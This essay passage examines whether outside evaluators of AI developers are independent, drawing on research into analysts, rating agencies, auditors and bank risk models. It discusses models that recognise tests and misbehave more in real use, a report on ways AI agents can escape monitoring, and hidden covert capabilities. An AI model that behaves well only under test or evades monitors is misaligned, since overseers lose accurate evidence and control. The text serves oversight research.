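The same suspicion may have contributed to a poor forecast about weapons risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI thought the forecast was low mainly because forecasters had underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but nobody could score the answers because the company dropped that category.

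Experts have made similar errors. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, and a reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while the previous best models had together solved three. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress on three other tests.

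The strongest case against automatically discounting insiders' forecasts is that a developer has often seen models that outsiders haven't, and this knowledge can matter more than outsiders' lack of a conflict of interest. Suppose a developer had correctly predicted a score of 82% on Cybench, and a reader who suspected hype had averaged that with the outsiders' 62%. The result, 72%, would have been 10 points too low.

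The case is strongest for capability claims that can be checked soon. Insiders and outsiders mostly answered different questions, so nobody can compare their accuracy as Lin and McNichols compared analysts. Outsiders' errors about test scores are also weak evidence of how well developers judge their own safeguards. But even a biased forecast can contain useful information. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' machine forecasts used analysts' forecasts as one of their most important inputs and still removed most of the bias.

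### Models that recognise a test

When the real outcome may take years to arrive, evaluators have to rely on a test instead. The bank that designed a bond may have tried out the rating agency's software, but the bond itself can't detect that it is being rated. An AI model may identify a situation as a test because it looks artificial, and then behave differently.

Suppose a model behaves badly in a share *a* of the situations it takes for tests and a share *b* of those it takes for real. It recognises a share *q* of tests, and mistakes a share *r* of real situations for tests. Then

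bad behaviour in tests = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

bad behaviour in real use = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

In a hypothetical example, a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 1.8% of real use, nine times the measured rate. The two rates match only if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or if it can't distinguish tests from real use.

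Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise. An outside evaluator who repeated them would get the same result, so the developer's score would be accurate even though its conclusion about real use was wrong. This can happen without anyone distorting a number, but a developer that wants a low figure has less reason to look for the problem.

A model may behave better in tests than in real use without hiding anything, because it may have learned in training to take extra care in situations that resemble a test. Tests can also err in the other direction, because a model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Tests then overstate how often it would misbehave when it knows the stakes are real, but it may still do damage if it mistakes a real computer network for an exercise.

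A better check is to compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work. OpenAI could do this with its forecasts of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour. A few weeks of records might be enough for common faults, but the records may contain no cases of something a model would do only in a rare and dangerous situation.

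## Who picks, pays and informs the outside checker

When outcomes arrive too late to keep a developer honest, readers depend on outside checkers who can look inside the company now. But a checker may want the developer to hire it again or keep giving it access, and its staff may hope to work for the developer later. Economists have measured how such pressures affect stock analysts, bond raters and pollution auditors, often by comparing their reports before and after the terms of their work changed.

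### More checkers can help or hurt

When two brokerage firms merge, they often end up with two analysts following the same company and dismiss one of them. In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) used these mergers to measure how forecasts change when a company loses an analyst for reasons that have little to do with the company. In the year after a merger, earnings forecasts for companies that both firms had covered became more optimistic, relative to forecasts for comparable companies. The effect was strongest for companies that few analysts had followed before the merger.

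Malmendier and Shanthikumar had found that affiliated analysts were more positive about stocks with more coverage, which seems to contradict this. But popular companies attract both analysts and enthusiasm, so comparing stocks with more and less coverage can't isolate the effect of competition. The mergers are better evidence because they are closer to an experiment.

Among rating agencies, competition may have had the opposite effect. Fitch was a distant third to Moody's and Standard & Poor's before it grew into a serious competitor, faster in some industries than in others. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015)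 accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings.

If both original findings are right, the likely reason is who chooses the checker. A company can't stop an unwelcome analyst from publishing, and investors can read as many analysts as they like. But a bond's seller decides which rating agencies to pay. Suppose several honest, unbiased checkers each make a random error with standard deviation *σ*.

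| Number of checkers | Typical error if readers average them all | Bias if the seller publishes only the most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *σ* | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71*σ* | 0.56*σ* |
| 3 | 0.58*σ* | 0.85*σ* |
| 5 | 0.45*σ* | 1.16*σ* |

Each extra checker makes the readers' average more accurate, but also gives the seller another chance of a mistake in its favor. Agencies would add to the bias if they lowered their standards to win the sale. In Bolton and colleagues' model of the ratings market, competition can also make ratings less useful by helping sellers shop around.

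AI developers choose their own evaluators, which puts them closer to bond sellers than to companies that analysts follow. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic, while preparing to list its shares, invited METR to examine its internal data. Anthropic had also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer. OpenAI announced four such arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

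| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | The newest models and their safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the system that monitors AI agents |
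| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

The developers don't seem to have sought out the most lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of all four of OpenAI's choices. One of them, METR, had published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) a month earlier, describing several ways for an AI agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring.

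But a developer can also influence the result by choosing the questions. The first phase of METR's alignment work at OpenAI covers a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The run is OpenAI's largest to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would miss a fault that appears only in other runs.

Anthropic dropped part of an assessment by METR about halfway through, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a known result, though it may have had a good idea of what METR would find. METR reported the change, so readers at least know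 which question went unanswered. Without that disclosure, dropping an awkward question would work much like ratings shopping.

### What changes when someone else pays

Moody's started charging bond sellers in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P began charging sellers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came only in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most reason to please the seller.

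This comparison measured how high the ratings were, not how accurate they were, so S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But a general correction would not explain why the ratings rose only where the conflict was greatest.

Rating agencies defend the issuer-pays model by pointing out that it lets them publish ratings for free. They add that investors aren't neutral either, since anyone who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. Both points are true, although the agencies have an interest in making them.

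Two Federal Reserve economists, Covitz and Harrison (2003), offered a more independent defence in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If agencies were protecting their clients, they would delay downgrades, and investors would see more of them coming. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this in about 2,000 rating changes and concluded that the agencies were mainly protecting their reputations. Their data predate the peak of the CDO boom, when much larger fees were at stake.

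A new rating agency's effect on existing ones also depends on who pays it. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) studied Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to its credit risk, and changes in those ratings gave investors more information. Xia thought S&P had become more worried about its reputation because investors could now compare its ratings with an independent opinion. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so other changes at those companies might explain part of the improvement.

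Together with the Fitch study, this suggests that adding a checker helps most when the people who rely on its work pay for it. But few readers of AI risk reports would pay for an evaluation, because most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid, as it does with free ratings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with another solution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit pollution audits, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors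 more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest people.

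The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that auditors who had been misreporting on a large scale could do honest work when their incentives changed. The result also depended on technicians being able to measure the same chimney again with another instrument. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe in this way.

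Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the clearest case of a developer paying its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture would try to make the newest models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies had other business to protect. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

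This arrangement may also fall short of Anthropic's own criteria. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on one client, but the partners who manage the account could still lose a great deal if Anthropic cancelled it, just as an analyst could lose a bonus with little effect on the rest of the bank.

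METR accepts no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, but developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for AI use. METR used the tokens for its Anthropic assessment mostly to analyse data, but Chan and Huamani reported that it also uses such gifts for its research and engineering. An evaluator can therefore lose something valuable by offending a developer, even if that developer has never paid it.

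Goodfire is harder to classify. The company studies the internal workings of AI models, and OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, one of OpenAI's assessors has financial ties to OpenAI's main competitor, which could bias it against OpenAI even as the hope of more work there biases it in OpenAI's favour.

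Governments could copy part of the Gujarat design by charging developers a levy and having an independent body assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some claims would be easier to recheck than others, and a second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests if the developer let both teams use the same version of the model.

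### Access and the next job

A company can reward analysts it doesn't pay by giving them information. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) compared how accurately analysts forecast a company's earnings, relative to other analysts, before and after they published a recommendation. Those who recommended the stock improved more than those who criticised it, probably because managers gave them more information. The difference disappeared after American regulators restricted private briefings in 2000.

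Companies can also favour friendly analysts in public. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts During Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts who gave more favourable recommendations were more likely to get the chance to question managers. The outside checker with the best information may therefore have got it by treating the company favourably.

Hopes of a future job can also affect judgement. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. It found that, compared with other agencies' ratings, these analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they left. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so they weren't lenient in general.

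But the prospect of a better job may also improve some work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that rating analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities. They seem to have been more lenient only on securities from their future employer, which were a small part of their work. AI evaluators are less able to benefit from this effect. Only a few developers build the most capable models, so the company that might hire an evaluator's staff is often the one they are examining.

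One member of the METR team assessing Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the same conflict. It also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help a reader judge the assessment, but they don't remove the incentive to go easy on the companies METR assesses.

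OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes disclosures and cooling-off periods meant to limit such conflicts. It also restricts what assessors may see and repeat. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought the pilot plausibly satisfied a weaker pledge that developers had made at the White House.

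Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will receive selected models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has kept the right to explain publicly what it couldn't assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will work on site for six weeks under its own terms, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

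The rule about conversations with employees may turn out to be the most restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about undocumented problems. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal, though readers may have to guess what it concerned.

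### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, shows that an outside checker can learn a lot from extensive access, though the public may see little of it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also had employee survey results. But they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

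METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale.

| Basis for the estimate | Recent improvement relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement (well-specified tasks only) | About 2 times |
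| Range that METR said would not surprise it | About 1.3 to 3 times |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing that index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The second row is a judgement, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labelled it a confidence interval. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved considered a rate of about two likely. At least one analysis produced a figure of 1.1, so the team could rule out the possibility that there was almost no acceleration only by preferring some analyses to others.

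METR got a lower result when it included other developers, and gave two possible reasons. Earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's look worse by comparison than they are. Only the first reason would mean METR's main estimate was too high.

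METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, but much less sure how much each of the other causes contributed. Its researchers had found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

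Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It was free to state its main conclusions and how much they depended on the redacted evidence.

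Anthropic's reason is plausible, particularly for a company that has called for slower progress. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

Anthropic's preferred answer is unclear, since a faster rate would please investors but alarm regulators. Unlike a rating agency, METR therefore couldn't have pleased the company just by choosing a higher or lower number. The pressure on its staff more likely affected how strongly they criticised the company, but they did criticise both the redactions and the August report.

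### A standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to define what makes an evaluator independent. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, full editorial control and protection from retaliation. It would also bar them from accepting payment that depends on their findings or having "other significant commercial business" with developers. Accenture is a major Anthropic customer, which appears to conflict with the last condition.

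The letter points to a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that both the forum and its standard are less independent than they appear. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced money from billionaires who had invested in AI companies through charities to evaluators. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how readers would react to a similar network connecting oil companies with the organisations that inspect them.

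Five days later, Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1 itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The AEF-1 checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who recently left the company, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical journals commonly ask about the previous few years instead. He gave the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, and the checklist did not show the earlier job.

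He also pointed out that AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. He gave Goodfire as an example, although he acknowledged that the public record shows only that Anthropic invested in it, not that Anthropic controls it. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the developer will invite it back.

Part of this criticism has a good answer. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover cases the checklist misses. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment at Anthropic, but it disclosed its team member's talks about a job elsewhere in its report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. He hasn't shown that any of the ties he lists changed an evaluator's findings. He anticipated some replies, such as that donors have moved their AI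 shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs, and responded that the overall structure would still damage public trust.

His objection about recent and future jobs is stronger, because Cornaggia and colleagues found bias in the period before an analyst changed employers. Asking about job talks and employment over the previous four years would put little burden on evaluators. Excluding everyone with such ties would do more harm, since many people who know how these tests can go wrong learned it while working at a developer.

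Some critics doubt that embedding evaluators can work even with full disclosure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't revoke the authority of its supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators.

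Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator with compromised independence may still tell readers more than an independent one who sees little. Let *π* be the chance of a serious problem before the evaluation, *f* the chance that the evaluator finds an existing problem, and *r* the chance that it reports what it finds. If it never invents problems, the chance that one remains after a clean report is

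*π*(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *πfr*)

Suppose *π* is 20%. A clean report lowers this to 17% if it comes from an outsider with poor access who finds only 20% of problems but reports all of them. It lowers it to 9% if it comes from an embedded evaluator who finds 80% but suppresses a quarter of them. With these invented figures, the embedded evaluator's clean report is more informative as long as it suppresses less than three quarters of what it finds. The calculation assumes that readers know roughly how often the evaluator stays silent. If they believe it reports everything, they will put the chance of a remaining problem at 5% instead of 9% and trust the clean report too much.

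### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

A government could give outside checkers authority that developers can't revoke. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which could lose its licence if it failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that would be subject to the proposal.

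Under this plan, developers would still choose and pay the regulator that checks them. Regulators might compete by finding cheaper ways to make AI safe, as Hadfield and Clark hope, or by being easier to satisfy. The outcome would depend on whether the government could recognise poor oversight before an accident. In effect, it would have to repeat the regulators' checks, as the technicians in Gujarat did when they measured pollution a second time.

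*A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model. These began in the 19th century, when boiler explosions led factory owners to set up shared inspection associations. The article urges governments to create trusted institutions for AI before the first disaster. Inspectors who work for a shared association can be less dependent on any one owner, and boiler inspectors see enough faults to learn from them.

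TÜV's modern successors compete for clients. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP while PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. Inspecting a company's procedures may reveal little when the company controls what inspectors see, and an AI evaluator with a narrow scope faces the same risk.

An insurer would have a different motive as a checker, because it loses money when it underestimates a danger. For this reason, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began in the 1860s to inspect the boilers it insured. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could then charge more for a model with weak safeguards or refuse to cover it.

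Relying on insurers to investigate risks works best for losses they can afford. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion expects to lose only $10 million. It would have a reason to investigate the first 1% of the damage and ignore the rest. Competition for clients could also push premiums below the true risk for years before a large claim exposed the error.

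Insurance wouldn't remove the personal ties that Bak-Coleman described, either. A co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI systems, also sits on METR's board. The connection could help the insurer find people who understand the models, but it also shows that a new kind of checker doesn't necessarily bring in new people.

### Hidden evidence and published data

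Seventeen days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI took a different approach and published its own numbers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had further training. A model gives a probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, so better predictions bring a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

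Outsiders could analyse this record without asking OpenAI what it meant. METR did so in *Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Earlier patterns in AI training would have suggested a slowdown. Anyone who suspects that METR chose a convenient starting date can repeat the calculation with another one. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can reanalyse most of the evidence behind the estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast.

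The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies and different measurements. A fall in prediction loss doesn't translate directly into a gain on tests, and neither measures danger. Publication also doesn't remove the developer's influence. OpenAI chose when to publish and measured the loss on its own code. Outsiders can check the trend in the published numbers, but without that code they can't repeat the measurements to see whether any number is correct.

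An embedded evaluator could fill that gap by confirming that the numbers are accurate and that no models are missing, leaving everyone to interpret them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was itself in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic. Some evidence would still have to stay secret, such as details of how to train a better model or make a weapon. The developer could often remove those details from a series of test scores or losses and publish the rest.

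## Why rare disasters defeat the usual checks

Large banks estimate how much their trading desks could lose in a day, and regulators can soon compare those estimates with actual losses. This works because the relevant losses are fairly common. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be much rarer, so a developer could underestimate the danger for decades without any event exposing the mistake.

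### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank's value at risk, or VaR, is the loss it expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank puts its one-day VaR at $50 million with 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Regulators call such a day an exception. They also use VaR to set the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses:

capital required = *k* × VaR

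Banks can hold less capital if they report a low VaR. To discourage this, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has supervisors count each bank's exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. The multiplier *k* rises with the count. It originally ranged from 3 to 4, and in the Bank for International Settlements' current table it ranges from 1.50 to 2.00. In both versions, the worst record raises the capital requirement by a third.

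| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Current multiplier | Chance if the VaR is accurate | Chance if losses exceed it twice as often as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

The last two columns assume that one day's result doesn't affect the next. Even with 250 results a year, a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

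### Banks that were short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, used exceptions to find out when banks understate their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and these banks averaged 0.54.

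The rate varied widely around that average. The banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards, so they were too cautious in calm years and much too optimistic in the crisis.

The crisis surprised almost everyone, so the jump alone doesn't show that banks distorted their estimates. Begley and colleagues therefore adjusted for each bank's usual record and for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. Banks that started a quarter with equity capital one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions in it. Extra risk-taking can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only 1% of days. They roughly calculate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. That would cut its capital requirement for trading, which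 averaged about $1.7 billion in 2008, by a fifth.

A poorly prepared bank might have both lost capital and had a bad risk model. To separate incentive from error, the researchers looked at the edge of the green zone, where scrutiny rises sharply. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it is careful, while a bank with four to eight can expect the extra scrutiny anyway and so has less to lose from another low estimate. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

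A bank with a persistently bad model would also have many exceptions both before and after, so this gap alone is weak evidence. Low capital raised exceptions most among banks that had already used up their allowance, which is stronger evidence. But the study had only 24 observations of such banks, and in the full sample this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was stronger when the comparison included only banks close to the cutoff. Low capital also had a larger effect after a bank's share price had fallen, and a still larger one in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed. An incentive to understate risk is the most likely explanation for the whole pattern.

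Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that when several banks lent together in a syndicate, those with less capital reported lower risk. This comparison can reveal bias even when losses are rare, because it doesn't depend on any borrower defaulting. To copy it for AI, several assessors with different stakes would need equal access to the same model.

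A bank's risk model is the closest financial parallel to a developer's assessment of its own AI, so these studies support the earlier suggestion that a developer is most tempted to judge its system favourably when its safeguards aren't ready. A developer's cautious record in easy years may therefore be a poor guide to what it will say when a high risk rating would be expensive.

### What a clean record can rule out

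The Basel count would hardly work for a loss that a bank expected on one day in 10,000. A bank with an accurate estimate would have no exceptions in 97.5% of years, and one that understated the frequency tenfold would still have none in 78%.

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening each year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would give such a record only 5% of the time:

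(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 years without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 3% a year. Supporting a claim that the risk is below one in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 years without one. The risk may be lower than the record can show, and a developer may have other good reasons to believe it is small.

A few years without a disaster also do little to help a reader choose between two low estimates. Suppose a reader thinks yearly risks of one in 100 and one in 1,000 are equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, the reader should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 52%.

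Pooling the records of several developers may help little, because developers build their models in similar ways, often from much the same data. Five developers with three clean years each have 15 between them, which would lower the upper bound from 63% to 18% if the years were independent. But if the developers share a flaw that could cause a disaster at all of them, the 15 years may be little more informative than three. Counting conversations instead of years makes the problem worse, because millions of copies of one model share every flaw in it. The record also becomes outdated quickly, since last year's models were less capable than this year's.

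### How small errors grew in AAA securities

Rating agencies had to make similarly fine distinctions. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that Fitch estimated a default rate of 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000, for company bonds with its top rating, and only 0.75% for those with the lowest of its ten investment grades. For company bonds, Fitch could draw on historical defaults. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the agencies had little data on those mortgages and had to rely more on assumptions.

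The safety of a loan pool's senior tranche depends on how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if both do. The tranche's chance of loss is 1% if the defaults are independent but 10% if the bonds always default together. Rating agencies could largely ignore this correlation when they rated one company at a time.

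Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many CDOs and sliced them again to create a CDO-squared. Coval and colleagues simulated one, starting with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half their money when a bond defaulted. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and had about a 2% chance of losing anything. After a second round of pooling and slicing, the new middle tranche had almost no chance of a loss and earned a AAA rating.

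The researchers then raised the chance that a bond would default from 5% to 7.5%. This lowered the bonds' rating only slightly, but the new middle tranche fell from AAA to the BBB band. At a 10% chance of default, that tranche lost half its expected payoff and fell off the rating scale. The first slicing magnified the error because the expected loss in each pool moved closer to the 6% at which the middle tranche starts to lose money, and the second slicing magnified it again.

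Many real CDOs had this structure. By 2006, according to Moody's, 55% of them by value held other structured products, up from 2.6% in 1998. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by assets such as mortgages, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of the 30 such tranches Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell from AAA to junk. A downgrade isn't a default, but a AAA rating is supposed to stay reliable for more than a few months.

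Honest error could have caused much of this damage. Subprime borrowers had become less creditworthy, and pools often held loans from the same places and years, so more loans defaulted together than the models assumed. Banks wrote down huge losses, which suggests that many people who sold these products believed in them. But the agencies also had a strong motive to be generous, since structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's adjustments favoured its clients.

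Changing who pays a rating agency could remove its motive to inflate ratings, but it would not supply the missing data on mortgages. The motive and the lack of data also made each other worse. In the simulation, assuming a default rate of 5% instead of 7.5% was enough to turn a BBB rating into AAA, and an honest analyst could have defended that assumption. Because banks could run the agency's software in advance, they could also design products to exploit its mistakes, even those made in good faith.

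### Multiplying small chances in a risk report

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment also breaks a danger into parts. As Mowshowitz describes it, the risk from each kind of misalignment is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Suppose a disaster requires three failures, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the combined chance is one in 1,000. If each chance is really 20%, it is eight in 1,000. If each chance is 10% but there is also a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that causes all three failures at once, the combined chance rises to 1.1%. That is 11 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw.

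According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that its claims depend on one another, and that many would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to hide what they are doing. He also disputes the company's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread but unknown misalignment. He argues that if the company had failed to notice such a serious problem, it had probably failed to protect against it too.

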